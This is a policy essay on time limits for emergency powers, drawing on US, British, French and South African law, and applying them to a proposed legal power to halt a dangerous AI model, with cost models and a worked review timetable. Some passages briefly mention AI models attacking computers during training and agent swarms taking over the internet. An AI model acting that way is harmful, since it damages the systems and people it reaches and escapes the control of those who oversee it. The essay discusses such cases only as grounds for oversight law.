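In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933. Four proclamations were still in force, the oldest from that year's banking crisis, and they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 in response.

The Act lets a president declare an emergency by signing a proclamation, which unlocks powers that other statutes reserve for emergencies, such as sanctions under IEEPA. The president can renew the emergency each year by publishing a notice. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. The original Act let Congress end an emergency at any time through a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to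 the president.

Congress lost that last check because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country. A statute let either house of Congress cancel such decisions, and the House of Representatives cancelled this one. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning ruled out ending emergencies by concurrent resolution, as the ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers* explains.

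In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress therefore needs veto-proof majorities in both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep (Aftergood 2019, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*). This means 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if the other 66 and the entire House vote to end it.

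In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. House leaders can also prevent a vote. In March 2025, they blocked a vote on ending an emergency that Trump had used to impose tariffs. They did this by passing a rule under which the remaining days of that year's session did not count as calendar days.

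The number of emergencies has grown. POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers* counted 34 in 2019. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* later counted 41, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the most recent of the three, counted 48. Counts differ partly because the status of some emergencies is unclear. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists one from April 1980 that no president seems to have renewed or ended. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, which suggests that the annual deadline gets little attention.

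The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). They have had some reason to, because American sanctions on Iran depend on it and relations have rarely been good. But presidents don't have to explain much in the annual renewal notices. In 2024, for example, the president extended the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 "because the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*.

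The regulations that Commerce used against Anthropic also relied on emergency powers for years. The old export-control statute had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Presidents declared emergencies six times between 1983 and 2001 to keep the regulations in force, according to the Brennan Center's list. The last declaration supported the regulations until Congress passed the 2018 Act. The president renewed that declaration again in August 2025, when a few leftover provisions still depended on it. The expiry date was supposed to make Congress reconsider export controls regularly, but it lost most of its effect once presidents could replace the lapsed law themselves and companies and legislators could carry on as before.

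### Ninety days at a time

A shorter limit can fail in the same way. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains that an order that may conflict with environmental rules can last 90 days, but the Energy Department can keep renewing it as long as it considers this necessary.

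The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025, under a plan that state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved. Days earlier, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open for 90 days. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the seventh such order on 13 November 2026. It lasts until 12 February 2027, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026). By then, the seven orders will have kept the plant open for 630 days. Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026) reports that the owner says it has already spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open.

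The department has used the same power to keep five other plants open. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) notes that, unlike in earlier emergencies, the grid operators hadn't asked for these orders. *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026) found that two of the six plants produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. When the department renewed the Campbell order in November, it said that the original emergency conditions "persist". Utility Dive reported that the department had used the same sentence, apart from a plural, to renew its orders for two plants in Indiana.

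The department's best evidence comes from the winter storms of early 2026. According to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), a spokeswoman said the Campbell plant had supplied over 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February, enough for hundreds of thousands of homes. That power was useful, but the figures don't show that the region would have lost power without the plant. They also support an order covering January much better than one issued in May.

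Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups sued. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, decided on 11 September 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously held that the department had exceeded its power. An emergency under the statute requires a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department in particular. The states are responsible for long-term planning of the electricity supply.

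The ruling came almost 16 months after the first order and more than a year after that order expired. The challenge formally concerned only the first order, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. Both sides asked the judges to decide the case anyway, because every later order would also expire before a court could rule on it.

The department asked the full court to rehear the case and then issued the seventh order. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, calls this defiance. The legal position is less clear, because a panel's ruling normally doesn't take formal effect until the court rules on any request for rehearing. But the department was relying on a reading of the law that three judges had just rejected. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the department's request, arguing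 that the ruling limits its powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The request was still pending in mid-November.

The orders keep a plant running, whereas a halt order takes a model offline, but a final order under the FRONTIER Act would also last 90 days. The bill has better safeguards, but an official who has already decided to continue an order can quickly write the new finding the bill requires.

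### Laws under which silence ends the measure

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them by a simple majority. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers can then make new ones, but both Houses must approve those too.

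Under a French law of 1955, the government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days. Only Parliament can extend it, by passing an ordinary law that sets an end date. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament passed five more, and the emergency lasted almost two years. Within weeks of the attacks, the authorities used their emergency powers to put two dozen climate activists under house arrest during a UN conference in Paris.

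The French votes still had some effect. In May 2016, Parliament extended the emergency but dropped the power to search homes without a judge's warrant. It restored that power in July, after an attacker in Nice killed 86 people with a lorry. The emergency ended in November 2017, but only after Parliament had put milder versions of several emergency powers into permanent law. A rule that emergency measures lapse unless renewed forces legislators to vote, but it doesn't reduce the fear that can influence their votes.

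Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency can last no more than 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly's members vote to extend it, for up to three months. Any later extension needs the support of 60% of members.

In the United States, the ARTICLE ONE Act would make a similar change to the 1976 Act. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the bill on 20 August 2026, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), from Cohen's office. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it in a joint resolution, and Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal. It could approve the emergency while refusing particular powers. The bill would limit debate so that a minority of senators could not block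 a vote. The REPUBLIC Act, a Senate bill from the previous Congress, would also have set a 30-day limit, according to JURIST's *The Art of Nonviolent Reform* (2025).

| Rule | First period | If legislators do nothing | Vote required |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US) | One year | The president can keep renewing | Two-thirds of both houses to end it over a veto |
| Section 202(c) orders (US) | 90 days | The Energy Department can keep renewing | A new law to end them |
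| Civil Contingencies Act (Britain) | Seven days after ministers present the regulations | The regulations lapse | Majority of both houses |
| 1955 law (France) | 12 days | The emergency lapses | An ordinary law |
| Constitution (South Africa) | 21 days | The emergency lapses | Majority of members, then 60% |
| ARTICLE ONE Act (US, proposed) | 30 days | The emergency lapses | Majority of both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds over a veto |

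The length of the time limit would have mattered for Commerce's order of 12 June, which lasted eighteen days. Without a vote, the order would have lapsed around 24 June under the French limit, and around 21 June under the British one if ministers had put it before Parliament on the following Monday. A 30-day limit would have had no effect.

The ARTICLE ONE Act would not have covered the June order, because Commerce acted without declaring a national emergency. The act also exempts emergencies in which the president uses only IEEPA, so a president who halted a model under that statute alone would not need a vote in Congress. That exemption is very large, since all but two of the first 33 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list involved IEEPA.

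Strict rules in one law can also push governments to use another with weaker rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers imposed lockdowns under a public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act. The public health law gave Parliament at least 28 days to approve urgent regulations. South Africa's government declared a state of disaster instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote, and it lasted more than two years.

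A justified measure could also lapse because legislators are not meeting. The House of Representatives held no votes for more than seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, during a dispute over government funding. The ARTICLE ONE Act would let congressional leaders recall members, but it would pause the approval deadline only if Congress were physically unable to meet, so the deadline would keep running during a political standoff. The law should provide another way, such as through a court, to extend an order against a dangerous AI model.

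### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a stricter version of the South African rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He was writing about terrorism and expected repeated attacks, each of which would tempt governments to take new powers permanently. He would let the president act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require a 60% majority, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

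A simple majority is a weak check when the president's party controls Congress. Under Ackerman's rule, the president would soon need votes from the opposition, and by the final stage 21 senators could end the emergency. This gives the president a reason from the start to avoid abuses that would alienate the other party. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with the most reason to look for abuse would see the evidence.

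On the invented figures used earlier (1 unit of harm a day against 50 prevented), a two-month halt requires about a 55% chance of danger. If nothing else has changed, a second two-month halt requires the same 55%, because the harm from the first is already done. A rising threshold therefore needs another justification. Ackerman argues that the legislature has had time to pass an ordinary law, so there is less excuse for still using emergency powers. For AI, another reason is that testers and engineers have had months to understand the flaw and try to fix it.

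Requiring an 80% vote lets a small minority end a measure that is still necessary, or demand something in return for its votes. An AI developer would only have to persuade 21 senators, and could start with those from its home state and those whose campaigns it had supported.

Congress also probably could not bind itself in this way, since a later Congress can repeal a statute by simple majority. The ARTICLE ONE Act itself states that either house can change its voting procedures at any time, as House leaders did with their calendar in 2025. But such tricks would be less useful under Ackerman's rule or the ARTICLE ONE Act, because leaders who blocked a vote would end the emergency, whereas under the 1976 Act they keep it in force.

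### Whether law can restrain a government in a crisis

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think such rules mostly don't work. They argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that only the executive has the information, speed and secrecy that a crisis demands, and that legislators and judges defer because they know this. In September 2008, for example, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue for banks, share prices plunged, and it passed a revised version four days later. Posner and Vermeule think elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do, because a president who loses the public's trust soon struggles to get anything done.

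The seventh Campbell order and the history of the 1976 Act support them. But courts have also stopped emergency measures. Four judges let work resume on the five offshore wind farms within six weeks. After the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs under IEEPA in February 2026, the president signed an order ending certain tariffs the same month.

Their argument is strongest for the first days of an emergency, when officials may know more than anyone else. By the third month of a halt, the developer, outside testers and a judge could all have examined the model, which would greatly reduce the executive's advantage. Public opinion is also a poor safeguard for a single company. Voters might notice if a popular chatbot disappeared, but few would follow a dispute over an unreleased model, and an unpopular developer would get little sympathy.

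Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worries in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that emergency powers written into law gradually become normal. He would keep the ordinary law strict and accept that an official may have to break it in an extreme case. The official would then have to admit this publicly and ask for approval. Legislators could pass a law protecting the official from liability or refuse, in which case the official might face a lawsuit or prison. President Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he raised troops without authority at the start of the Civil War and then asked Congress to approve it.

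This would have the advantage of putting the risk of a needless halt on the official who orders it. An official who might go to prison for an unjustified order would want to be fairly sure about the danger. However, Gross's approach relies on officials admitting that they broke the law, and governments nearly always insist that they followed it. In June, for example, Commerce cited existing export rules as the basis for its letter.

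Lincoln's approach also works badly when the official needs people outside the government to act. Lincoln could give orders to soldiers, but an official who wants to stop a model needs the developer's engineers to do it. A company that disagrees about the danger could ignore an order with no legal force. If it obeyed, its customers might sue it for cutting them off.

Gross and Frazier both worry about normalisation, though Frazier's warning is specifically about AI. Justice Robert Jackson made the same point in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. He wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies that line to the current administration.

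### Evidence from other countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested some of these claims. In a 2018 study, they reported that about 90% of constitutions contain emergency provisions and at least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), they scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gains by doing so. They compared these scores with the number of people killed in natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

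Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, and that the effect was stronger where declaring an emergency was easier. If these powers helped governments save lives, countries that grant more of them should have had fewer deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this result, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

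That explanation fits the worry about halt orders, but the study is weak evidence for it. Badly governed countries may both write generous emergency powers and prepare poorly for earthquakes, in which case the powers didn't cause the deaths. The study also measures only constitutional provisions, while many governments act under ordinary statutes or ignore the rules. The US Constitution contains very little about emergencies, and the scores leave out the 1976 Act, IEEPA and the Federal Power Act.

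A flood is also a poor model for a dangerous AI system. After a flood, much of the work is moving people, food and equipment, and a government can do most of that without special powers, but it needs legal authority to stop an unwilling company from running a model. The findings are a good reason to doubt that more executive power automatically leads to a better response, but Congress can't use them to decide how many days a halt should last.

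### Whether legislators should vote on one company's model

Under legislative confirmation, Congress would vote on whether an AI such as Fable stays offline. This would make politicians publicly responsible for a long halt. But most members of Congress couldn't judge a report on a jailbreak, and some of the evidence might be secret. They would also hear from lobbyists for the developer and its rivals, and from a president who might dislike the company.

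*Chadha* is a warning against such votes. The House cancelled permission for Chadha and five other people to stay in the country after a committee chairman said they did not meet the legal criteria. It held no debate and took no recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that the House had taken on the job of a court without any of the protections a court would have given him. A company facing a vote on its model could lack the same protections.

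The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom a congressional committee had accused of subversion. Courts have been more tolerant when Congress restricts a company for security reasons. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a ban on federal agencies using software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and in 2024 it rejected a similar objection from TikTok. A vote to keep a dangerous model offline would probably survive too, since its purpose would be safety, but that purpose would be harder to argue if legislators had given speeches about punishing the company.

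A court is therefore better placed than Congress to decide whether one company's model should stay offline. Congress should receive the order and the evidence, in confidence if necessary, and can question the officials responsible. Because of *Chadha*, it could not give itself the power to cancel an order by resolution without the president's agreement. But it could set a time limit in the original law, after which officials would need a new Act to keep the order in force.

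A vote makes more sense when a halt affects many companies or has lasted for months. In those cases, the question is usually general, such as whether anyone should be allowed to sell a model with a certain ability, and legislators are supposed to answer such questions. Congress could also make the halt power itself expire every two or three years. It would then have to review how officials had used the power before renewing it, without deciding any one company's case.

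Expiry dates like this sometimes work. In March 2020, a section of the Patriot Act that had allowed investigators to collect business records lapsed after the two houses of Congress failed to agree on new safeguards. But the history of export controls suggests that the law should also forbid the president to keep a lapsed halt power in force by declaring an emergency.

### What a renewal should require

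To extend a halt, officials should always have to present test results, rather than just state that the danger persists. The test should take place after the previous order, on the current version of the model with the developer's latest repairs in place. An independent team should run it where possible.

The new evidence can simply show that the original danger remains. If the original jailbreak still works after the developer claims to have fixed it, that is a good reason to continue the order. If only new dangers counted, officials would have to release a model even though its flaw remained. If the jailbreak no longer works, officials should have to lift the order unless they can give another specific reason to keep it.

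After officials stop a training run, testers can still use the saved weights to test the model. A developer might refuse access, hoping the order would expire for lack of evidence. The law could treat a refusal as grounds for a short extension that ends when the developer cooperates.

Officials should also show that they have used the time to prepare a slower remedy, as the Supreme Court expected the SEC to do during its trading suspensions. During 18 months of Campbell orders, the Energy Department had plenty of time to ask Congress for a new law or to persuade Michigan's regulators to change their plan. An agency that asks for a third extension before starting any slower procedure is probably using the emergency power for convenience.

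The length of an extension should depend on the reason for it. If engineers need five days to train a new filter, officials have no reason to ask for 90. Shorter extensions mean more paperwork, but an agency that seldom issues halt orders could manage that.

### Stopping the same order from returning under a new name

Any time limit gives officials a reason to let an order lapse and issue another. If they reissued a 30-day order after every one-day gap, the model would still be offline about 97% of the time.

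The ARTICLE ONE Act tries to prevent this. If Congress doesn't approve an emergency, the president may not declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of that president's term. That phrase is open to interpretation. In June 2000, President Clinton declared an emergency to protect Russian assets connected with a deal on uranium from nuclear weapons. In 2012, a year before it expired, President Obama declared a new emergency that in practice protected the same property, according to the Brennan Center. That substitution was harmless, but a lawyer could reasonably have argued either that the circumstances were the same or that they were different. The ban would also end when a new president took office.

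A halt law could be more precise, because people can test the products it covers. It could bar a second order based on the same weakness or ability in the same model. If officials halted a model in March because of one jailbreak, they could not halt it again in April because of a slightly reworded version.

Officials could still evade a limit on repeat orders by describing the danger differently or switching to another statute. The simplest protection is to limit the total number of days a model can be kept offline, instead of the number of orders. Congress could allow, say, 45 days per model in any twelve months, under all federal emergency powers combined. Relabelling an order would then gain officials no extra time, and judges would not have to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same danger.

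But a much worse flaw might be found in a model after its 45 days have been used up. Officials should be able to act on it, provided that a judge approves the new order before it takes effect. Approval would take perhaps an hour if a judge is on call, which is a reasonable delay in a second emergency involving the same company. The judge could compare the new evidence with the earlier orders and test results, making a recycled accusation easier to spot.

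A developer could also try to evade an order by making a small change to its model, renaming it and putting it back on sale. The law should therefore treat every version built from the same weights as one model, both for applying an order and for counting days toward the time limit.

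## How the checks work together: a worked timetable

A halt law could include most of the checks discussed so far, because they apply at different times. Officials write their reasons when they sign the order, a judge hears both sides a few days later, and an expiry date matters only after several weeks. Congress still has to choose whether the model stays online while the judge decides. A simple cost model shows what that choice depends on.

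### The cost of waiting for a judge

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *h* the harm per day if a dangerous model keeps running, *c* the daily loss from halting a harmless one, and *r* the number of days that review takes. Under prior review, the model runs for *r* more days, which does harm only if the danger is real, so the expected loss is *p* × *h* × *r*. Under after-the-fact review, the model is offline for those days, which is a waste only if it is harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*.

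Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is $10 billion, *c* is $50 million, *p* is 2% and *r* is five days. On average, prior review costs 0.02 × $10 billion × 5, or $1 billion, while acting first costs 0.98 × $50 million × 5, or $245 million. Acting first is better whenever *p* exceeds *c* / (*h* + *c*), which is about 0.5% here.

The length of the review doesn't affect this threshold, because a longer review raises both losses in proportion. In the earlier 50-to-1 example, a longer halt needed stronger evidence because the loss it prevented stayed the same size. That calculation suits a danger like a weapon design, which has to leak only once, while this one suits an attack that adds damage every day.

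American judges know this reasoning from disputes between companies. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) used the same inequality to decide whether a maker of surgical staplers had to keep supplying a distributor until their trial. He noted that the calculation should also include harm to third parties, so *c* should include the losses of a halted model's customers.

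Posner said he did not mean to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket". *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a 1987 law review article, nevertheless called his efforts "an abomination in theory and practice". The criticism has some merit here, since nobody can measure the harm from an attack that hasn't happened, but the formula still helps identify which guesses matter most.

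The guess for *c* is fairly safe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day from all its products. Halting one model would cost less than that, and many customers would switch to rivals, who would gain part of the revenue Anthropic lost. Even if the loss were $137 million a day, the figure used in earlier examples, the threshold would rise only to about 1.4%.

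The guess for *h* is much more speculative. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Spread over a month, that would be roughly $10 billion a day. The July attack on Hugging Face did far less damage.

The next table shows how likely the danger must be for acting first to be the better choice. The right-hand column assumes that halting a model still in testing costs $1 million a day, mostly in idle chips and staff time.

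| Daily harm if the model is dangerous | Popular model ($50 million a day to halt) | Model in testing ($1 million a day to halt) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 33% | 1% |
| $10 million | 83% | 9% |

Officials should usually go to a judge before halting a popular model that might do $10 million of damage a day. They can halt an unreleased model on quite weak evidence, because few people lose anything if the officials are wrong. Congress could also let officials halt a model before going to a judge only when the danger is above a certain size, as the FRONTIER Act would through its definition of catastrophic risk.

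### When the assumptions fail

In the model so far, judges always reach the right answer, companies obey orders completely, and officials order only halts they believe are necessary.

Judges will sometimes be wrong, especially when they have only a few days and incomplete facts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. If judges are wrong equally often before and after an order takes effect, their mistakes add the same cost to both designs, so they don't change which is better. But they do make an expiry date more valuable. If a judge wrongly upholds an order on day 5, a lapse on day 21 limits the further loss to 16 days, or $800 million.

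A halt may also stop only part of the harm, for example because other people have copies of the weights. If it stops half, the threshold for acting first doubles to about 1%, and if it stops a tenth, the threshold rises to about 5%. A company can also go further than an order requires, as Anthropic did in June, which raises *c* because users the order didn't mention also lose the model.

Dishonest officials are the biggest problem for the case for acting first. The 2% chance of danger applies to orders issued in good faith, and an order issued on a pretext has almost no chance of preventing a disaster. If officials issued three pretextual orders for every honest one, the average chance of danger would fall to 0.5%, the break-even point. If the share of pretextual orders were any higher, making officials wait for a judge every time would be cheaper, even though the wait would cost an average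 of $1 billion per honest order.

The number of pretextual orders also depends on the rules. An official who wants a concession has more to gain from an order that can last for months than from one a judge will examine on Wednesday. Suppose no judge is involved, honest officials correct their mistakes within 5 days, and a dishonest one keeps a harmless model offline for 18 days. That abuse costs $900 million, more than the $755 million that acting first saves on an average honest order. A prompt hearing therefore makes acting first worthwhile by shortening each abuse and making abuse less tempting.

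Officials also risk less than a private company that asks a court for the same kind of order. The stapler distributor had to post a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the temporary order proved wrong, but federal court rules exempt the government from posting one. A right to compensation would make the government bear some of that risk.

### An hour at the start

On these figures, a five-day wait is too expensive, but an hour's wait may not be. One more hour online costs an average of about $8 million (2% of $10 billion, divided by 24). Each needless order that a judge stops in that hour avoids five days offline, which would cost $250 million. The check therefore pays for itself if it stops more than about 3% of needless orders.

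This assumes that the judge never blocks a justified order. Blocking one justified order in a hundred until the full hearing would add $10 million to the average cost, and the check would then have to stop between 7% and 8% of needless orders. A judge who looks only for obvious defects, such as the wrong model's name or a missing test report, should rarely block a justified order.

### From hour 0 to day 45

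The following timetable lets officials act quickly but requires them to provide more evidence the longer the model stays offline. The exact deadlines are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Two officials sign the order and a page of reasons, then send the evidence to the court and as much as possible to the company | The order has no force |
| Hour 1 | A duty judge checks for obvious defects while the company prepares to comply | If no judge answers, the order takes effect provisionally |
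| Day 3 | Government testers report on the closest rival models, and the hearing begins | The agency must explain the missing results to the judge |
| Day 5 | The judge rules after hearing both sides | The order lapses, unless the judge extends the deadline once by a few days |
| Day 21 | The judge decides whether to renew the order, based on a new test of the latest version | The order lapses |
| Day 45 | Congress passes an Act if it wants the halt to continue | The order lapses |

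A five-day deadline for a ruling is demanding but realistic, since judges already meet it when a pilot disputes an emergency order. A shorter deadline would save $50 million a day if the model were harmless, but it might not leave time to test the rivals. By day 21, engineers have had time to repair the model, so the judge can consider whether it is still dangerous rather than whether officials were right to worry.

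### A real emergency

Suppose officials learn on a Friday evening that criminals are using a popular model to shut down banks and hospitals, doing $10 billion of damage a day. They issue an order, and the company switches the model off in 90 minutes, the same amount of time Anthropic reportedly had in June. The attacks do about $625 million of damage in that time. If officials had to wait five days for a ruling from a full hearing, the attacks would do $50 billion of damage.

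The judge upholds the order on day 5, after reading the victims' records. The company's first repair fails a test in the third week, so the judge renews the order on day 21. A second repair works, and officials lift the order on day 30. None of the checks delays the original halt, because the judge does the first one while the company is preparing to switch the model off.

The timetable's weak point in a real emergency is day 45. If the second repair had failed too and Congress was not in session, the order would lapse and the attacks could start again. On these figures, running a dangerous model for one day does as much harm as keeping a harmless one offline for 200 days. The law should therefore let the judge extend the order a week at a time when Congress cannot vote, but only if the agency has clear and convincing evidence that the danger continues. The extensions should end soon after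 Congress returns, so that officials have a reason to ask for a vote.

### An honest mistake

The June order would have gone differently under this timetable, even if everyone had acted in good faith. The letter to Anthropic contained no details, but a page of reasons would have let the company's engineers answer the specific claim that night. Government testers could have spent the weekend checking whether other models found the same vulnerabilities.

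If the testers had found by Sunday evening that they did, honest officials could have lifted the order after two days, at a cost of $100 million. If the officials had been unconvinced or too embarrassed to lift it, the judge could have ended it by Wednesday 17 June, at a cost of $250 million. The actual order lasted eighteen days, which would cost $900 million on the same assumptions.

The timetable would also have given outsiders a public hearing for their objections. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reported that by the Monday after the order, when Anthropic was due to meet Commerce officials, more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding a reversal. Under the timetable, the hearing would have begun at about the same time. The experts could have told a judge with the power to restore the model what defenders were losing.

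Most halts would probably end like this. If each order has a 2% chance of being justified and officials issue five in a decade, there is about a 90% chance that all five are mistakes. Acting first is still the better choice on the arithmetic, but the public might lose patience with a power that had never stopped a real danger, and companies might comply more slowly each time.

### A political pretext

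Suppose an official wants a company to accept a government contract and finds a minor flaw in its best model. The official writes a careful page about software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention the contract. The second official might refuse to sign, and then the order does no harm. But one who knows only what is on the page will probably sign, and the duty judge will find no obvious defect.

The test results on day 3 are the first real obstacle. If rival models have the same flaw and the official can't explain why only this one is offline, the judge can end the order without knowing about the contract. Because the agency had to bring the case itself, the order ends by day 5, at a cost of $250 million, even if the company is too frightened to argue.

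A flaw that no rival shares is much more useful to a dishonest official. The judge may uphold the order on day 5, and the company must then repair a flaw that would never have justified a halt by itself. If the repair passes its test, the order ends by day 21, at a cost of up to $1.05 billion. If the official keeps finding reasons to doubt the repair and the judge accepts them, the model stays offline until day 45, at a cost of $2.25 billion. That is a lot for a company to lose over a contract, but without a limit the official could keep the model offline even longer.

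| Case | When the order ends | Cost under the timetable | Cost of an open-ended order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | When a repair works | About $625 million before the halt takes effect | The same |
| Honest mistake | Day 2 to day 5 | $100 million to $250 million | $900 million if it lasts eighteen days |
| Pretext, with a flaw that rivals share | By day 5 | Up to $250 million | $4.5 billion if it lasts ninety days |
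| Pretext, with a flaw that no rival shares | Day 21 to day 45 | $1.05 billion to $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion if it lasts ninety days |

These costs exclude anything the company concedes while its model is offline. They are also based on the same loss every day, but a dishonest official can choose the week when a halt would do the most damage. Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing named its conflict with the Trump administration as a risk to investors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). A five-day halt just before a company sells its shares could cost it far more than $250 million.

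The timetable also does nothing when the threat of an order is enough to make a developer halt, because there is no order to review. Requiring officials to tell Congress when they ask a developer to halt would only partly help, since they could leave out a threat made over the phone.

### What a halt buys

A halt can prevent one model from doing enormous damage and still have little effect on how fast AI advances. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no particular incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

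The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the next day that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who wrote up the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because staff can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the eventual training run can use them.

The group wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, so a low figure supports its case for stronger measures. But its explanation makes sense regardless, and its estimates for other policies are much higher. Lifland expects that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power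 from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. Both policies would restrict research continuously, whereas Anthropic's delay affects only the start of one training run.

The two-to-three-day estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it is a poor measure of what a halt achieves once a dangerous model exists. If a model is doing $10 billion of damage a day, taking it offline for six weeks prevents $420 billion of damage, even if the rest of the industry continues at full speed. Stopping one training run for six weeks achieves very little if the worry is that some company will build a dangerous model next year.

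For similar reasons, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that blocking dangerous deployments is a bad way to slow progress. A company's research can be stolen and misused even if the company never releases a dangerous model. This is a good objection to using halt orders as a substitute for a general slowdown, but not to using them against a model that is already causing harm.

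Halting a training run can serve either purpose. If the model is attacking other computers during training, stopping the run helps immediately. If officials are worried about what the finished model might do, the benefit comes mainly from the safety work people do during the halt. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. If 100 of them worked on safety for the full six weeks, they would do nearly 12 person-years of work. A halt order should leave a developer free to do the same, and officials should ask at each renewal what the time has achieved.

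People who disagree about a general pause can still agree on an emergency power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants a pause, but both think the government should be able to block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei adds that officials should have to follow a well-defined process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Congress could therefore pass a halt law with deadlines like these without first deciding how fast AI should advance.
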